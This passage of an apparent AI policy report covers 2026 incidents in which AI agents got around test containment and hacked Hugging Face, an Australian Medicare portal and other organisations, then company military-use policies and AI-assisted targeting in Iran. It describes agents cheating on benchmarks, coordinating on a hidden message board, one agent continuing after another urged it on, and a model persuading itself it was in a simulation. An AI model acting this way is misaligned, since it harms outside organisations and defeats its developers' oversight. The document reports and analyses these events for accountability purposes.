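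Some practitioners doubt that AI has yet changed the kinds of attack organisations face. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, accepts that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. But as of mid-September he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. His best guess is that criminals don't need them, since years-old flaws still get them into plenty of networks. He offers this as an impression and asks readers to correct him.

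His view fits Anthropic's evidence better than it might seem. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available tools, and Anthropic thinks the greater danger is AI speeding up every stage of an attack rather than producing exploits at scale. Sanabria also suggested that a cost of even tens of thousands of dollars might deter attackers, but a typical run in AISI's December tests cost a few hundred dollars, which makes that argument less reassuring.

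AI agents did use zero-days against a real company in July 2026, however. The agents were OpenAI's.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. It had detected the intrusion itself, using AI-assisted monitoring, and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model the system used.

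Safeguards on commercial models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. The attacker was a company's internal research model, but the staff had supposed that the attacker used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

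OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The companies' first accounts differed on how the agents got in, and the timeline OpenAI published in August included elements of both.

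OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents then went looking for the answers to their test at Hugging Face. Agents running the internal research model did most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

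Most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and a few withdrew. One hesitated for this reason but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

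According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets there. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

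OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the agents' improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people who led this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

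### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had noticed. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The intrusion took place on 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia).

OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task, to find out about public spending on medicines, and the agent broke into the site after the site denied it access to some of the information. Isolating hacking tests more carefully would not have prevented this, because the task did not look like a hacking test.

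According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Officials checked three other government websites that OpenAI's agents had visited and found normal use of public information.

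The delay angered the government. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing past runs for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the notice went to a general government mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

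The government also had delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at the warning email about a day and a half after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public on 24 September. Before the announcement, government staff worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach before they were ready to.

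### Intrusions during other developers' tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, the security firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra.

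Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted from Anthropic's post that six of the runs led to the three incidents, and that four of those six affected the same organisation. The rate was about one run in 23,500. Intrusions this rare would be hard to notice in a small trial, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several unless it contains its models better.

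Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards. The configuration does not fully explain what happened. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar quoted the company's description of Mythos 5's reasoning. According to that description, the model correctly recognized that a step it was considering would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

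AISI reported a similar problem on 4 August. Mythos 5, again without safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. These failures can therefore happen under different companies' methods, and also when an outside evaluator runs the tests.

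### How long it took for anyone to know

| Intrusion | When it happened | Who found it | When the company knew | When the victim or public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July, after missed warnings from late May onwards | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 18 June 2026 (US date) | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | 11 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the government told the public on 24 September |
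| Three organisations, by Claude models | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | Between 23 and 30 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |

The dates of the attack on Hugging Face's production systems come from Dubach, who went through the companies' accounts of the incident.

In all three rows, most of the delay in disclosure came before the company knew what had happened. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident and one more day to disclose it. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case and at most a week to publish it. OpenAI was slow at both steps in the Medicare case, taking 54 days to notice and another 30 to send an email. A legal duty to report promptly would therefore have shortened only the smaller part of each delay, unless it also required companies to look for such incidents.

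Hugging Face caught the agents in its production systems and cut off their access two days after they entered. This prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to conduct reviews. OpenAI's review of past runs uncovered the Medicare intrusion. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In OpenAI's defence, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside its own network, which set off the investigation that led to Hugging Face. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the connection if Hugging Face had not already published. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) stresses that the victim had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI noticed anything. It also relays a claim by unnamed insiders that OpenAI had seen such behaviour before. The warnings from May and June partly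 support this claim.

Self-reporting still has some value. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Nobody would have known about those intrusions if Anthropic had not disclosed them. OpenAI also volunteered the Medicare case, though late and to the wrong address.

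The public learns only what a company chooses to look for and publish. An outside checker could correct this only with access to the same records. OpenAI's review covered what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No outside body could read more than a small fraction of them by hand, so it would need automated tools it trusted, or would have to check the company's searches rather than repeat them.

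### Pauses and new controls

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the parameters of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run resumed on 28 August.

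The pause mattered because training had contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that agents in an earlier training run had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and that some had been rewarded for results they got this way. One agent received a high reward after copying the program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

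OpenAI also extended its use of automated systems that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had these systems before the attack but did not run them on the tests in question. It now requires them for all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the claim is about the system in late August, after the company had spent a month studying this attack, and the system might not detect a different attack as early.

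A new rule deals more directly with OpenAI's failure of judgement on 27 June, when the staff on call had an alert but let the test continue. Staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI decides which those are.

OpenAI published a technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour on the same day. None of the misuse cases received as much outside scrutiny, though this investigation came after the harm and OpenAI had agreed to it.

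Anthropic also suspended some of its testing and announced on 31 August that it would resume. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company planned changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and an independent review by METR. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks for a solution outside the limits. But it says that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance.

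## Company policies and defence contracts from 2018 to 2026

Military use of AI normally requires the developer's agreement, whereas nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic planned the intrusions of 2026. Several of the largest developers had to change their own rules before they could agree to military use. OpenAI, Meta and Google all dropped or relaxed bans on military work within a period of about thirteen months.

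| Company and date of change | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for the US government, its contractors and four allies |
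| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned uses, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" |

### Google and Project Maven

Google adopted its rule in response to a staff revolt. In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, according to the Future of Life Institute, but employees thought it would lead to larger defence work. In April 2018 thousands of them signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google decided not to renew the contract and dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud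 contract.

Days after confirming that it would leave Maven, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else with the "principal purpose" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them. It also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an open letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong". He was less impressed by the clause on surveillance that violates international norms, asking in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, "Who and what dictates the norm?"

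The weapons pledge also had a gap. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is arguably not a weapon, and its principal purpose is arguably to find things rather than to injure people. A manager could have read the pledge as permitting Maven, so the staff protest probably did more to end that contract than the pledge would have.

Google returned to defence work well before it changed the principles. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. In December 2022 Google and three other companies won places on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In 2024 Google dismissed more than 50 employees after protests against the Israeli contract.

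On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, the company's blog post announcing the change, gives two main reasons. The first is that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks for it. The second is the global competition for AI leadership. Google believed that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that "supports national security". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, objects that the company broke a promise it made in response to the Maven protests and replaced it with vague language.

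EPIC has a point about the wording. Google's 2018 AI principles called for weighing benefits against risks for technology that might cause harm, but banned weapons whatever the benefits. The 2025 version keeps the weighing and a commitment to international law but drops the ban, so Google can now weigh weapons projects as it does other potentially harmful technology. It has turned down at least one since then. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones.

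### The 2026 staff letter

Google's staff protested again on 27 April 2026, when more than 560 employees published an open letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. Hours later the news site The Information reported that Google had already signed a deal for such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Many of the letter's signatories worked at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models. The terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind had kept its technology out of military and surveillance work.

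Google's deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a version of the "any lawful use" standard, which limits use only by law. The two sides agreed that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But they also agreed that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safeguards, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

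Experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought the phrase "should not be used for" imposed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, described its limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

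Google answered that it was proud to support national security, and named logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of its work. It said it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Neither reply deals with the complaint about enforcement, because a company can sincerely oppose a use and still sign a contract that gives it no way to stop it.

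A DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that about a thousand people had signed the letter by early May. At least 3,100 had signed the 2018 letter. Google did not back down. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had since shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees used to organise. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the deal.

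Google also had more to lose than in 2018 if it refused the Pentagon's terms, as some staff wanted. Its classified work is an amendment to a $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). That contract is worth at least twenty times as much as the Maven contract. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused.

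### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI removed its ban with much less notice. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "military and warfare" as one example. The rewritten policy kept a ban on weapons but left out those words. In its public changelog, OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy "clearer" and more specific to each service, and did not mention the military.

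A reporter noticed the change anyway. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson first explained that a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" was easier to remember than a long list. He later added, more directly, that OpenAI made the change because it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

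Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, thought OpenAI's new policy put legality ahead of safety, since developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that the company would now be able to support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons, narrowly defined. She thought this distinction was disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

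OpenAI's later partnerships largely matched Suchman's prediction. In October 2024 the company published a statement embracing national security work. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones, radar and missiles, to use AI in systems that defend US and allied forces against drones. This is close to weapons work even in the narrow sense, though the intended targets are unmanned aircraft. OpenAI justified the partnership by saying that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems.

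In June 2025, OpenAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in both warfighting and administration. An agreement in February 2026 then brought its models onto classified networks. The company's November 2026 usage policy allows national security work if OpenAI approves it, whereas less than three years earlier the company still prohibited military use.

OpenAI describes its July 2026 principles as an "evolution" in response to changes in AI, safeguards and the threats governments face. It argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors". It consulted staff across the company and had David Kris, an outside national security expert, help run the process. In August it announced an initiative to help the institutions that oversee national security agencies review AI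 systems that work at machine speed. It said small teams using paper-era methods could not keep up.

OpenAI plans to apply the principles by building up "case law", in which each decision about a government customer guides later ones. It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security duties, but does not promise to publish them. Courts publish their decisions, which lets anyone check whether judges treat like cases alike.

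OpenAI's public wording also leaves room for judgement. In a written reply that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes national security decisions "without appropriate human review". Google uses "appropriate" in the same way in its statements on autonomous weapons. The word is reasonable because a missile defence system and a list of suspects need different kinds of review. But neither company gives outsiders a test for whether a particular review was good enough.

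### Meta and Anthropic

Meta's earlier ban on military use was unusually hard to enforce because its models at the time, the Llama family, were open-weight. Anyone who had downloaded Llama could ignore the licence without Meta knowing. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies and defence contractors, and for the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Its first partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. In September 2025 it extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the EU.

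Meta presents this work as a patriotic duty. It also argues that governments can train an open-weight model further on classified data and run it on their own devices without sending anything to another company. The argument is sound, but the same arrangement prevents Meta from checking how governments use the model. Meta would therefore struggle to monitor whether they use it ethically and in line with international law, as it says they must.

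Meta and Anduril are also developing headsets and glasses that would let soldiers order drone strikes by voice and eye movement. The designers intend any strike the system recommends to require approval from the chain of command, according to the Future of Life Institute, which cites MIT Technology Review.

Anthropic reached classified networks earlier than most of its competitors. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. The partnership let US intelligence and defence agencies use Claude inside a classified environment that Palantir ran. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers to use in work such as intelligence analysis, strategic planning and operational support. These models "refuse less" when they handle classified material, and agencies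 were already using them when Anthropic announced them.

A model that refuses to read about weapons or informants is useless to an intelligence analyst, so there is a good reason for Claude Gov to refuse less. But refusals by the public version of Claude therefore don't reliably show what a government user would see. Anthropic justified its national security work as a defence of democracies against autocratic rivals. It excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its Pentagon contracts.

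### xAI, Mistral and the customer's responsibility

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, sought government work from the beginning. In its public statements it has emphasised getting frontier AI to soldiers, and has had less to say about limits. In September 2025 it offered its Grok 4 models to every US federal agency for 42 cents per agency for 18 months, a price that plainly had more to do with winning users than with revenue. The Pentagon chose Grok for its own AI platform in December and reached a deal for classified use in February 2026. In January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had promised military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected in March that Grok had given users advice on committing murder and terrorist attacks, and questioned whether it belonged on classified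 systems.

Mistral, a French developer, makes the fullest case for letting customers set the limits. It has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, and defence provides 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a European maker of strike drones, to develop models that help military systems interpret their surroundings and communicate with operators. In May 2026 it announced a five-year partnership with Airbus, including its defence business.

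That month, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He argued that a defence ministry "has considerably more legitimacy to make decisions than us", and called people who object to such work "ideologues". He accepted that Mistral was responsible for choosing its customers. He signalled that its smaller models could go into drones and autonomous weapons.

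His argument about legitimacy is strong on whether a democratic state should fight and whom it should treat as an enemy. It is weaker on whether a particular model can tell a soldier from a farmer, which the supplier may know more about than the ministry. Anthropic raises this kind of objection to fully autonomous weapons when it says today's frontier models are not reliable enough. A supplier could defer to the ministry on whether to fight and against whom, and still refuse a sale because it considers its model too unreliable.

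### The Pentagon's awards and agreements

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for "a variety of mission areas". The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each award, or $800 million in total, but these figures do not show what it paid. OpenAI's award may be the same one it had announced in June.

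In December 2025 the Pentagon was expanding GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. Grok's inclusion covered sensitive but unclassified information, for up to three million users. By May 2026, after five months, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform and written "tens of millions" of prompts, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. If the total was 50 million, the average user wrote about 38 prompts in that time, or fewer than two a week, and was not relying on the platform for daily work. The Pentagon also claimed, without giving examples, that its staff had cut many tasks "from months to days".

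The same announcement, on 1 May 2026, dealt mainly with classified networks. The Pentagon had reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up working on open-weight models. All eight agreed to let their technology be put to "lawful operational use". Anthropic was notably absent. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier. It described the purposes broadly, as combining data, improving situational awareness and helping "warfighter decision-making".

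Two months later Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing else about the agreements. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, whether their terms were identical, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Her main objection was to the standard of staying within the law, which rules out less than it seems to. No US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, she wrote, and the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that include personal information about Americans.

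### Allegations about Chinese developers

American companies usually announce their defence contracts. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do not acknowledge military work, and much of the public case against them comes from the US government, a military and commercial rival of China. The evidence differs considerably between the three companies.

The evidence is strongest for military use of DeepSeek's models. In February 2025 Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, according to the Future of Life Institute, citing Reuters. The South China Morning Post reported the next month that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek for non-combat work, including in its hospitals. Neither report shows that the company helped. Its models are open-weight, so Norinco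 or a military hospital could have downloaded one without asking the company.

In 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had given China's military and intelligence services support beyond access to its open models. If true, that would make the company a military supplier. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its alleged military role, which is weak evidence either way. As of June 2026 the US government had not put it on a trade blacklist.

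Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, when the department added it and ten affiliates. Exporters need a licence to supply them, which the department will normally refuse. The department said the companies advanced China's "military modernization" through AI research. Z.ai replied that it "strongly disagrees" and that the decision lacked a factual basis. In the listing, the department did not identify a weapon, contract or military unit that used Z.ai's models.

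Alibaba's documented links to the arms industry are old and do not involve AI models. Alibaba and Norinco founded a satellite-positioning company in 2015 and worked together on satellite navigation in 2019. In October 2025 the US deputy defence secretary told Congress that Alibaba belonged on a list of companies that aid the Chinese military. The Financial Times then reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba supported Chinese military operations against targets in the United States, but said it could not verify the claim. Alibaba called the assertions "completely false" and the leak a "malicious PR operation" meant to damage a trade deal between the US and Chinese presidents.

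A fair comparison would apply the same standard to the American companies. If a foreign army downloaded Llama and put it in a vehicle, that alone would not show that Meta had armed that army. The US companies' ties to their country's military are much better documented publicly than the Chinese companies' ties to theirs, perhaps partly because the Pentagon announces its purchases much more openly.

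### Permission and actual use

A contract is good evidence that a company was willing to allow a use, and a rewritten policy is good evidence that it wanted the freedom to allow it, but neither is much evidence of how soldiers use the model. In early 2026 the Pentagon had permission to use Grok on classified systems, but a Pentagon official confirmed that it had not yet started. Conversely, when OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024, The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested US military personnel were already using it for paperwork, probably from before the change. In April 2026 the Pentagon was still using Claude, according to Axios, weeks after it had ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products.

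Broader permissions give less information about how the military will use a model. OpenAI's partnership with Anduril is for defence against drones, which gives a fair idea of the model's purpose. "Lawful operational use" could mean translating a maintenance manual or ranking targets for an air strike. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection, with which tools, and how it checks the results. Reading the eight companies' contracts would not answer her questions, because they could permit all of these uses whether or not the Pentagon has adopted them.

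## Reports of AI in military operations

Armed forces publish very little about how they use AI models in war, far less than AI companies publish about hackers who misuse the same models. Most of what the public knows about AI in US military operations in 2026 comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources. Officials acknowledge using AI, but only in general terms.

### How a targeting system works

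The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google left in 2018. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts. Computer vision software, trained on drone video and other imagery, picks out objects such as vehicles, and a single display combines the results with data from satellites, radar and text reports. Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

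Suppose planners are considering whether to target a building beside a naval base. They first bring in data, including satellite images, intercepted messages and the building's entry in an intelligence database. That entry may be years out of date, but on a modern display it looks as recent as one written yesterday.

Computer vision then marks objects in the images, but it can mistake a bus for a military truck. Even a correct label can mislead people, because recognising a vehicle does not reveal who is inside. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim.

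A language model seems to be used at a later stage, to summarise reports and rank possible targets. It might omit the only report that mentions children, or present a guess as a fact. Even a model that makes no mistakes will rank a building highly if a database wrongly labels it a naval headquarters.

People then review the proposed target. In the US military, these reviewers have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Reviewers in a hurry may assume that someone else, or the software, has already checked how old the data is. Finally, a commander gives the order and a crew launches the weapon. The crew works from coordinates, which don't show whether the target is a school or a barracks.

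Some accounts give the language model a larger role. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes Maven as built on Claude, but that can't be true of the whole system, because US forces were using Maven's computer vision in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, years before Claude existed. If a report says that "AI" found a target, the AI may therefore not have been a language model.

Claims about Maven's speed vary even more. Officials told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of the hours it used to take. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* claims that the time to deliver targeting information fell from 12 hours to under a minute. These figures probably describe different tasks, and neither comes with a published measurement. It is safe to say that Maven makes the work much faster, but the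 size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post, states that US authorities used Claude in the operation. It gives no detail about the model's task, which could have ranged from translating documents to helping plan the raid.

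The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Two unnamed sources told the Post that Maven, with Claude built in, had proposed hundreds of targets during the preparations, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Sources also told the paper that this was the first time the US military had used the technology in a large-scale war. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond.

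In June, Manson and Chang similarly reported for Bloomberg, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, that US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, was using a version of Maven that included Claude and other AI tools. The tools helped generate "points of interest" and speed up operations.

Officials speaking on the record have been much vaguer. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that a "variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Neither quotation mentions Claude or target selection, and both would be true of a system that only sorted reports.

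Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology because of a contract dispute. Agencies had six months to remove it, so using Claude in Iran did not necessarily break his order.

Central Command says it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly 325 a day afterwards. These rates don't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because staff had chosen many of the targets before the war and many people can review different targets at once.

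The campaign also showed a limit to what faster targeting can achieve. O'Connor cites Axios's sources as saying that by July Cooper had told his superiors the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

Anthropic revealed in September that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

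### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

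Published death tolls differ considerably:

- 150 students, according to Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, whose figure Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm
- 168 to 180 people, according to Iranian authorities in March, as given in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*
- at least 175 people, most of them children, in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, also from March
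- more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, in Bloomberg's September investigation
- 156 civilians, including 120 children, in O'Connor's November article

The *AI Safety Index* itself gives about 120 in one place and 175 to 180 in another, partly because some counts cover only children and others cover everyone. The totals also fell after March, as Iranian authorities identified remains. Searchers never found three children, which may explain why some counts include 120 children and others 123. The later figures are probably better, though they still depend heavily on Iranian records.

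The school taught boys and girls on separate floors. An Iranian-American journalist quoted by Fox News thought it was a girls' school and doubted the early reports because they included dozens of boys.

### Rival explanations

Trump at first blamed Iran. That is very unlikely, because the missiles were Tomahawks and the United States is the only party to the war known to have them. By 11 March news organisations were reporting that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the US responsible. According to those reports, Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. As late as 14 July, Trump said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened.

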